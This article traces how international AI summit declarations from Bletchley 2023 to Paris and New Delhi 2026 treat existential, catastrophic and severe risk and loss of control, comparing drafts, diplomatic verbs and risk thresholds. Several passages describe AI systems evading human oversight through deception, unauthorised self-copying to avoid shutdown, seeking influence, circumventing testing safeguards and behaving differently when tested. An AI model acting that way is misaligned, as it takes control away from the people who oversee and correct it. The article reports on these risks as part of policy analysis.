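# Existential Risk in International AI Declarations

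## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) and issued joint declarations on how it should develop. The declarations state political intentions and are not legally binding. Their wording still matters to people who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity or take away its control over its future, because the summits are among the few places where rivals such as the United States and China have described the dangers of AI in the same words.

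The wording of international AI declarations has changed a great deal. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023, UK government text). In New Delhi, in February 2026, a much larger group endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm" (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026, copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade). A change of membership cannot explain the difference, because the embassy's list of New Delhi endorsers includes 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The United States, China and the United Kingdom endorsed both declarations.

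Some campaigners saw this as a retreat from the gravest problem that AI poses. Others thought Bletchley had been the mistake, because it drew attention to speculative disasters and away from people whom AI systems already harm. Both positions raise the practical question of whether AI companies do anything differently when governments name such a danger in a declaration.

### How the phrase came before governments

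On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, as the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief and a Turing Award winner like Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

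The organisers thought people found it hard to voice concern about the worst outcomes, and they wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared it. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views people can express in public without seeming eccentric. The sentence proposes no treaty, law or pause, which probably helps explain why the heads of competing companies could all sign it. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said he wanted both the industry and governments to confront the possibility of "a threat to human existence".

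The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy organisation and think tank founded in 2014 with staff in the United States and Europe, works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. FLI endorsed the extinction statement, which it had not written, on the day of publication in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), and added its own policy demands. It called for international agreements modelled on the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Within countries, it wanted developers (the companies and laboratories that build the most capable models)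 to show that a system was safe enough before releasing it, as drug companies must for new medicines. FLI also complained that the laboratories had not slowed down, although their leaders had just agreed that their work might endanger everyone.

Five months later the British government convened the first summit. The main meetings and texts since then are:

- **1–2 November 2023:** AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
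- **21–22 May 2024:** AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- **10–11 February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris
- **18–19 February 2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- **21 September 2026:** *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement by national leaders
- **9 November 2026:** *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, a text of governments and companies

New Delhi was the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The two Paris texts are easy to mix up, and the one from November 2026 has two names. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

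### Existential, catastrophic and severe risk, and loss of control

Negotiators can accept one of these terms and strike out another because the terms measure different things.

*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Because permanence defines the term, it also covers a world in which people survive under AI systems they can never again overrule. Politicians have used the word in another sense. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described an old man who loses his healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts the speech. Harris was making a serious point about priorities, but she was describing a risk to one person rather than to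 the species.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. If someone used an AI model to design a virus that killed ten million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity as a whole would recover. Laws that use the term set a threshold for it, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but the summit declarations do not. Any existential disaster would also be catastrophic, so a government can agree to the word "catastrophic" without admitting or denying that extinction is possible, which makes the term useful to diplomats.

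*Severe risk* comes from the Seoul texts of 2024 and refers to dangers from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, that would be unacceptable without safeguards. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two examples: a model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state actors in obtaining chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Because the term takes into account both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, the same model could pose a severe risk without safeguards and a tolerable one with them. Ministers therefore planned to identify thresholds at which the danger would become severe, which testers can work with more easily than a forecast of extinction.

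*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. For example, before its developer can shut it down, a system might copy itself to computers the developer cannot reach. The term refers to the kind of failure, whatever its severity. Engineers might fix the problem in a weekend, or it might lead to an existential disaster.

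Definitions of loss of control vary, and whether it has already happened depends on which one is used. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment whose 2026 edition draws on more than 100 experts, deals with systems that operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the scenario as hypothesised in its summary and adds that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Under a looser definition, loss of control is harder to call hypothetical. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the leaders who signed it had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems.

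The declarations use different combinations of these terms. The Bletchley text contains "catastrophic" and "issues of control", but neither "existential" nor "extinction". The delegates had discussed existential risk, since CSIS reports their view that the systems of 2023 "do not present an existential risk", but they left the phrase out of the text they all had to agree on. The Paris text of November 2026 contains "loss of control" but not "catastrophic", so its signatories accepted that people might lose control of AI systems without taking a position on how bad the consequences could be.

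### How governments write a declaration, and what its verbs concede

The Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument of political or moral force, which states do not sign and ratify as they would a treaty. According to the UN thesaurus entry *Declarations*, those who issue one still "materialize a commitment of will" even though no legal norm backs it.

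The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on the codification of international law, has been drafting an account of how to tell that a text is not legally binding, which the chair of its drafting committee presented in June 2026. According to Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, this depends on what the participants intended, not on the text's title. A statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient". Without one, lawyers have to infer the intention from the text and its circumstances as a whole. The Bletchley declaration has no such statement, but it also has no procedure for ratification or for settling disputes, and its promises are repeatedly qualified with "as appropriate", so it would be hard to argue that the participants meant to bind themselves. Some committee members noted, however, that a non-binding agreement can later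 serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty (Fife 2026).

The host government writes the draft, and officials from the other countries negotiate it, mostly before any minister arrives. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the New Delhi summit, the secretariat of the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft of the declaration to national officials in Brussels (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The number of participating countries was still blank, and the list of endorsers read "A", "B" and "C". The rest matches the final declaration almost word for word, apart from some corrected spelling and grammar, so any bargaining over the substance was nearly over by then.

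A host that wants to go further than its guests can publish its own statement, as the UK government did with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), but only the declaration has the other governments' agreement. States may also endorse a declaration late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text in October 2024, and the list of New Delhi endorsers grew from 89 countries and organisations to the 91 listed in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

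Much of the negotiation concerns verbs, which diplomats rank by strength. Guides for environmental negotiators set out the ranking. In a 2012 table from IUCN Japan, the Japanese arm of a conservation union, "note" is the weakest response to someone else's initiative, "welcome" is stronger and "endorse" is the strongest; "recognize" ranks below "emphasize". UN CC:Learn's *Climate negotiations terminology* places "noting" in the preamble, where governments give background, and "resolves" in the operative part, where they act. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted on 7 September 2001, states that both terms are neutral and express "neither approval nor disapproval". None of these conventions governs an AI summit, but they are a fair guide to how an experienced diplomat understands each verb.

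| Verb | What a government concedes by using it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| resolve | An intention about its own conduct | Bletchley: to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI |
| affirm | A position that it would find awkward to deny later | Bletchley: frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
| recognise | That something is true or important, with no promise to act | New Delhi: "the importance of security in AI systems" |
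| encourage | A wish about what others should do | Bletchley: that "all relevant actors" be open about how they will measure harmful capabilities |
| take note | That a document exists | New Delhi: a voluntary charter on wider access to AI |

The Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm has none of these verbs. It begins "There is potential for" and states a fact without committing the governments to anything. They make their promise a paragraph later, where they resolve to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act", with each government deciding for itself what is appropriate.

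### Three things that "forcing developers" can mean

Calls to force AI developers to consider existential risk conflate three demands, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One demand is that governments name the risk in a declaration. A declaration doesn't compel companies to do anything, but it can give officials a mandate and a budget. The *International AI Safety Report* exists because the nations at Bletchley asked for it (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU have each nominated an adviser to it.

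Developers also sign commitments themselves. At the time of the Seoul summit, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to a UK government press release, they would set thresholds, with advice from governments, at which they would consider risks unmanageable. In November 2026, nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris text together with nine governments. This arrangement falls outside the International Law Commission's draft definition of a non-binding agreement, which covers states and international organisations but not private entities. A company that ignores such a commitment may lose customers or staff, but no regulator can fine it for that alone. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris text has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s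 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The remaining demand is that the law require developers to assess the risk, with penalties if they do not. This is the only demand that involves "force" in the ordinary sense. Most of what FLI asked for in May 2023 was of this kind, whereas the extinction statement it was supporting did not ask for any law. Someone could consistently want strict legal duties to test for loss of control but see no point in some ninety governments declaring that AI might end the human race. A government could also sign a strongly worded declaration because it did not intend to legislate. Law and declarations have moved in opposite directions. When governments endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "risk", a Californian law requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk had been in force for seven weeks.

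## Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024: catastrophic harm and severe risk are written in

The Bletchley Declaration's gravest warning is in its fourth paragraph, which is six sentences long and covers only frontier AI. The three paragraphs before it cover the benefits of AI, its spread into daily life, and familiar problems such as bias and loss of privacy.

### The frontier paragraph, clause by clause

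The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrower systems that could cause harm. The narrower systems matter because a model trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen even if it could not hold a conversation.

The second sentence names two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intended. The clause therefore refers, in very mild language, to systems that do not pursue those goals and that people struggle to direct. Many readers could miss that 28 countries had just accepted one of the main worries behind the extinction statement of May 2023.

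The governments say they are concerned partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They say they are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that frontier systems may also amplify disinformation.

The declaration then refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which may be "either deliberate or unintentional". Those two adjectives match the two sources of danger, misuse and failures of control, so "catastrophic" applies to both. The sentence gives no scale, probability or date, and it does not identify the victims. In the Guardian article *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk*, Stacey and Milmo (2023) wrote that the signatories saw a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", a phrase that does not occur in the declaration.

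In the last sentence, the governments affirm that deepening their understanding of the risks and of possible responses is "especially urgent", but they do not say that it is urgent to respond.

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable...* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted an earlier, blunter draft dated 16 October 2023. British officials had circulated it to the countries attending and hoped to settle the text by 25 October.

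| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How control might fail | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control" |
| Rank of misuse and control problems | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
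| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Systems for which developers bear special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The first change matters most. The draft described AI systems that try to gain influence. This is close to the core argument for existential risk, which is that a capable system with almost any goal would find influence useful and might resist people who tried to take it away. The replacement wording could equally describe a chatbot that ignores its instructions. Negotiators also removed "dangerous" throughout but kept "catastrophic", perhaps because it doesn't commit anyone to a theory of how the catastrophe would happen. Milligan and Deutsch wrote before the text was final, so their report cannot show which government asked for which change.

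The word "existential" does appear in a document from the summit, though not one that governments negotiated. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries of the first day's roundtables, which Britain published as chair and expressly not as its own policy. Josephine Teo, then Singapore's communications minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Her summary includes the view that current models pose no existential risk, and a doubt about whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evades human control. It also records "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI and mentions the possibility of a pause in some aspects of frontier development, but none of these points appear in the declaration.

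The summary of a second roundtable, on the effects of AI on society, used "existential" differently, describing the known risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. The UK government's overall summary the next day referred to an "urgent threat" to the same things.

### Everyday harms, innovation and the duty of developers

The signatories also call bias, privacy, fairness and human rights "critically important" and affirm the urgency of dealing with them. This wording is roughly as strong as the wording on frontier risks, but the plan of work gives these problems less attention. The declaration's only agenda is "for addressing frontier AI risk" and has two items: building a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks, and developing national policies to keep people safe from them. For everyday harms, the governments mostly welcome what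 other international bodies are doing.

Between its warning of catastrophic harm and its promise to cooperate on frontier AI, the Bletchley Declaration includes a clause on regulation. The clause states only that countries "should consider the importance of" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so a government could pass no AI law and still claim to have followed it.

The UK, which hosted the summit, passed no AI legislation for the time being. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, saying six weeks after the summit that the government planned no AI bill in that session. She expected every country to legislate eventually but did not want to "rush to legislate" and stifle innovation. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that the government's white paper had proposed a legal duty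 on regulators to have regard to its AI principles, and asked what harm a one-clause bill could do. Donelan replied that ministers first needed to understand the risks better. The frontier paragraph also puts understanding before action.

The declaration gives developers a heavier duty than anyone else, affirming that they have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through measures including safety testing and evaluations. It also encourages "context-appropriate transparency" about how developers plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. It does not specify who should check those plans or what should happen to a developer that has none.

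Participants had discussed much stronger measures. The roundtable on developers, which Donelan chaired, concluded that company safety policies were "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation. According to the chair's summary, several participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Another suggestion was that governments might presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, with "gates" to pass at certain levels of capability. The participants left these ideas for the summits in South Korea and France.

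### How Britain brought in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

According to CSIS, British officials limited the summit to the safety of the most advanced models and pointed out that existing forums either dealt mainly with other questions or consisted of advanced economies. The summit included nine countries, among them China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

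Inviting China was the politically risky step. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called the decision difficult but correct, and credited Britain with acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Carnegie was not a neutral observer, since its staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit. Chinese experts do seem to have been familiar with the subject. Around the time of the summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, jointly warned that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades.

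The agenda also avoided the issues most likely to divide the two powers. Delegates discussed cybersecurity threats from criminals and other non-state actors, while CSIS notes that much of the concern in Washington was about China itself. Military AI was not a main subject on either day.

The order of business also let China accept a general description of the danger without joining an arrangement for inspecting models. All the countries endorsed the declaration on 1 November, and on 2 November a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should test new models before release. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, writes that China also signed the testing plan, but this is probably a mistake. The chair's summary attributes the plan only to "a number of countries", and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that Britain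 had invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Union wanted an international process on frontier safety and an agreement that fit its own AI legislation, including the attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. The final text allows each country to classify risks according to its "applicable legal frameworks", which suited the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation. The United States had little to concede, because days earlier the White House had issued an executive order that required certain companies to tell the government about the training and testing of advanced models that could threaten national security.

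Britain thus obtained three important signatures easily, because the declaration asked none of the three powers to change course. That is a reason not to read the declaration as proof of a deep consensus, though some observers hoped it might lead to one. Sim (2023), in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, quoted a foreign policy expert who thought AI could join climate change among the "new ballast stones" of the US-China relationship. British diplomacy alone does not explain why the declaration could include a strong word in 2023, since the same powers later signed texts without it.

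### Too little about extinction, too much about the future

People who feared extinction regretted that the text did not mention extinction or a takeover by AI, but many had expected less. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where such risks are often discussed, one response to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* praised the number and importance of the signatories and hoped for later agreements "with teeth". Meyer (2023) gave a modest verdict in Fortune, under the title *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*.

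The opposite complaint came before the summit opened. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO, published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Cantwell-Corn (2023) set out the letter's argument in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, written for Connected by Data, the campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. Their own examples were people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, and communities under biometric surveillance or discredited forms of predictive policing.

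The letter's signatories did not deny that future AI might be dangerous, but argued that dealing with present harms first would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They also objected to the guest list, and the evidence supports them on that point. CSIS reports that most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit met at a separate venue because they were not invited to Bletchley Park. The signatories' complaint about emphasis fits the declaration less well, because the final text, published after their letter, has a full paragraph on the harms they cared about. They could fairly reply that the paragraph led to no programme of work.

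Delegates inside had the same argument. Cuéllar, who then led the Carnegie Endowment and chaired one of the roundtables, recalls that some urged the meeting not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs while it pursued dangers that "may appear more abstract". Few denied that those problems were important. He also recalls a well-regarded private-sector delegate warning that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might behave in rogue ways that people would find difficult to control. In the final closed session, leaders and company heads discussed the more technical problem of how to define the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous.

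### Seoul turns catastrophic harm into severe risk

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit in May 2024, which produced two main government texts. National leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and a larger group of ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts.

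| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| China | Endorsed | Not a party | Attended, did not sign |
| Gravest description of the danger | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "the broad range of risks" | "severe risks" |
| Responsibility of frontier developers | "particularly strong" | "particular" | "particular" |

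Neither Seoul text contains the word "catastrophic", so the word disappeared from the summit declarations nine months before Paris. The leaders' declaration contains little about danger of any kind. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and its annex promises cooperation between the AI safety institutes that several governments were setting up to test models. The declaration also weakens Bletchley's wording on developers' responsibility by dropping an adverb, although it notes the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had just made.

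The ministers went into more detail, extending their example of help with chemical or biological weapons to the means of delivering them. Their other example was a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and they listed deception, unauthorised copying and the circumvention of safeguards as ways it might do so. Capability and propensity require different tests. An evaluator measures capability by testing whether a model can deceive its operators when instructed to try. Propensity is a tendency to do so without being asked, which is harder to establish because the model may behave differently during testing.

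The Seoul ministers were more concrete about loss of control than the Bletchley governments. In October 2023, negotiators had deleted the sentence about AI systems that seek influence at humanity's expense. Seven months later, ministers accepted much of the same idea in technical language. Comparing the summits only by whether "catastrophic" appears would miss this change.

Ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Read literally, this excludes models that developers use only inside their own companies, where a failure of control could also begin.

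China was the most important absentee from the list of signatories. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had endorsed the Bletchley text, also did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) stressed that China had attended in person and had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but gave no reason why it did not sign. The regulatory news service MLex reported that China was at the ministerial meetings but "is not part of the agreements".

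Journalists and researchers mostly criticised the lack of enforcement. A columnist in The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) counted six agreements, pledges and statements in less than 24 hours, most of them settled before the delegates arrived, and thought that none could be enforced. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it "problematic" that companies would decide for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. The columnist still saw some value in the meeting, because a deadline had given everyone a motive to sign and a shared description of the problem might make the harder technical negotiations possible. The ministers had set themselves a task and a date, so it is possible to check whether that happened.

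### What became of the promise to propose thresholds

Ministers planned to identify risk thresholds, the levels of danger or capability at which agreed safeguards or a halt must follow. They would work with companies, academics and civil society to determine when a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and would define the capabilities that could create such risks. Their stated ambition was "developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

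"Plan" and "ambition" are weak words, and the ministers hoped to have a set of proposals ready. British ministers described something firmer. The government's press release said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* went further, saying that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", a commitment the ministerial text does not contain.

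Much of the follow-up work took place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, although the Seoul statement had not given it this task. In *Seeking your views* (2024), the OECD invited the public to comment by 1 October 2024 on what kinds of threshold would be useful and what should happen when a system exceeds one. At about the same time, researchers from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts. They linked their work to the Seoul summit and presented preliminary results in November to an expert group, whose minutes the OECD (2025) later published.

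On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session at a university outside the city. According to the programme in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), the organisers cited the ambition ministers had set in Seoul to have proposals for thresholds ready by the Paris summit. In the first panel, titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", experts were still debating whether thresholds were a good idea.

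The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2025), an account of the discussion, explains part of the difficulty. American aviation regulators can require the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight hour, because aircraft have a fairly narrow purpose and a long record of accidents. Frontier models have neither, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure with confidence. Some participants replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The session ended without a proposed threshold, and the organisers listed open questions, including what should happen when a system crosses a threshold.

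The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for Paris, proposed interim thresholds that governments would keep revising. The think tank argued that reasonable but imperfect limits would protect the public more than waiting for better science would. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds.

The full results of the expert survey appeared six months after Paris, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 experts invited to respond to 98 statements, 166 took part. The paper distinguishes several kinds of threshold. One is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Another is based on what the model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A third is based on the probability and severity of harm, which is closest to what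 people care about but which nobody can yet estimate reliably. The Seoul ministers had asked for both the level of risk and the dangerous capabilities in a single sentence, without saying how to derive one from the other.

Most respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them and that public authorities should be able to enforce them. Most also thought a company should disclose publicly when it had exceeded a threshold. They did not agree on what else the company should then do, though a threshold is of little use unless exceeding it requires some response. Schuett and colleagues ran the survey because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate, and respondents were divided on how to set them and how many there should be. The researchers also cautioned that they had never asked respondents directly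 whether thresholds were the right tool, so the results may overstate support for them.

Companies and campaigners took the idea further than governments did. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic wrote thresholds into their own safety frameworks. On 22 September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines for AI. An article published by the OECD in support of the call cited the Seoul summit as evidence that governments already recognised the urgency of common thresholds.

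In January 2026 a British parliamentarian asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability in frontier models that would trigger action. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer from Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department that Donelan had represented in Seoul. He said that other ministries, such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, were responsible for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, including defining thresholds for harm, and that his department did not set thresholds in other departments' areas. He did not say whether those ministries had set any thresholds, though they may have some that they keep secret.

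## Paris, February 2025: the catastrophic-risk wording is left out

Fifteen months after Bletchley, most of the same governments signed a declaration that does not mention catastrophic harm, severe risks or loss of control. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) came out of the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It is 799 words long, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The published list of signatories includes 22 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley text, among them China, which had not signed in Seoul. The other six are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

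The meeting was also much larger than Britain's. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain had capped its summit at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS thought the larger size made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest and investment.

### The leaked draft and the final text

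The week before the summit, the AI policy publication Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January and published it in full in *Leaked*. The secretariat of the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated a second version to national officials on 7 February.

| Subject | Draft of 30 January | Version of 7 February | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No stated limit | Civil uses of AI only, in a footnote | Civil uses of AI only, in a note at the top |
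| Other forums on AI governance | Signatories "take notes of" their work | Signatories "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance | Signatories "take notes of" their work |
| Founders of a platform for public-interest AI | Unnamed | Unnamed | Nine countries named |
| Dialogue on AI governance | No footnote | No footnote | Footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process |
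| Catastrophic harm, loss of control, risk thresholds | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The final statement was almost identical to the leaked draft, though Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called it identical. The paragraph on safety is the same word for word in all three versions. At Bletchley, negotiators had started with a blunt warning and softened it. The Paris draft had no such warning eleven days before the summit, and no government got one added.

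### Six priorities and one named risk

The signatories affirmed six priorities: making AI more accessible to reduce digital divides; keeping it open, inclusive, ethical and safe; helping innovation while avoiding market concentration; encouraging uses that are good for workers; making AI environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance.

Some of these came with practical measures. France, India, Germany, Kenya and five other countries launched a platform and "incubator" for public-interest AI, to support shared data, models, computing power and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they also said their solutions would focus on "open AI models", which outsiders can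 download and adapt. Supporters of open models see them as a way to reduce a few companies' control over AI. The drawback for safety is that a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

The word "risks" appears once in the statement, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", a reference to false or manipulated content. The same paragraph begins by calling for progress on "Trust and Safety". Technology companies use that phrase for keeping abuse and deception off their platforms, and the one risk the signatories name falls within that work.

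The signatories of the Paris statement "commend" the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits in international cooperation on AI safety, but they only "note" companies' voluntary commitments. The statement doesn't mention the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for this summit, and it sets no new date for them. It also omits the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition had just appeared. Instead, the signatories reaffirm their commitment to a scientific panel planned at the United Nations.

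The Paris statement also leaves out the particular responsibility for safety that the texts of both earlier summits gave developers.

### What the Future of Life Institute had asked for

FLI had sent President Emmanuel Macron its requests on 26 November 2024 in *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, written by its summit lead (Bello, 2024). Some were addressed to individual governments about their national policies. The requests that the summit or its hosts could have met fared as follows.

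| FLI's request | Result in Paris |
|---|---|
| A common understanding of how severe global AI risks are, "chiefly loss of control risk" | Not met |
| A session of independent experts on how likely loss of control is | Not met on the main stage, though side events covered the subject |
| A live demonstration of dangerous capabilities, and a joint test of one model by two national institutes | Neither features in the statement |
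| Red lines for autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception | Not met |
| A promise by leading companies to accept independent verification of their systems | Not met in the statement |
| The Seoul commitments and the work on thresholds written into the EU's code of practice, and the commitments given a legal footing elsewhere | Not met in the statement |
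| Companies' safety frameworks submitted before the summit and open to scrutiny | Partly met: many companies had kept their Seoul promise, but none presented its framework at the event |
| A forum that kept all the major governments, including China | Partly met: China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not |
| A balance of companies, officials, academics and civil society | Partly met: all of them came, but CSIS describes investors and the rest as attending almost separate summits |
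| An announcement of the next host | Met: the French presidency named India, though FLI had suggested Singapore |
| A foundation for public-interest AI, with a fund for small models and good data | Largely met through the new platform |

FLI got roughly what France already intended to do. Its failed requests would have either required governments to agree on how dangerous frontier AI is or restricted the companies that build it. The most ambitious was for red lines. FLI described these as a consensus emerging among leading experts "from China and the West", but governments may take much longer than experts to agree on such limits.

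The final version of *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), dated 6 February, added a proposal to split later summits into two tracks. In one, the countries with the most capable AI and the large companies based there would discuss the governance of general-purpose systems. The other would take up wider questions of public interest. FLI probably knew by then what the Paris statement was likely to say, since the leaked draft was already a week old. According to CSIS, FLI later urged countries not to sign the statement.

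### Why France changed the subject

France had moved away from frontier risks long before the text leaked. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that France had already "deprioritized those risks" in favour of its own vision of AI governance. That month Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the plan on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024).

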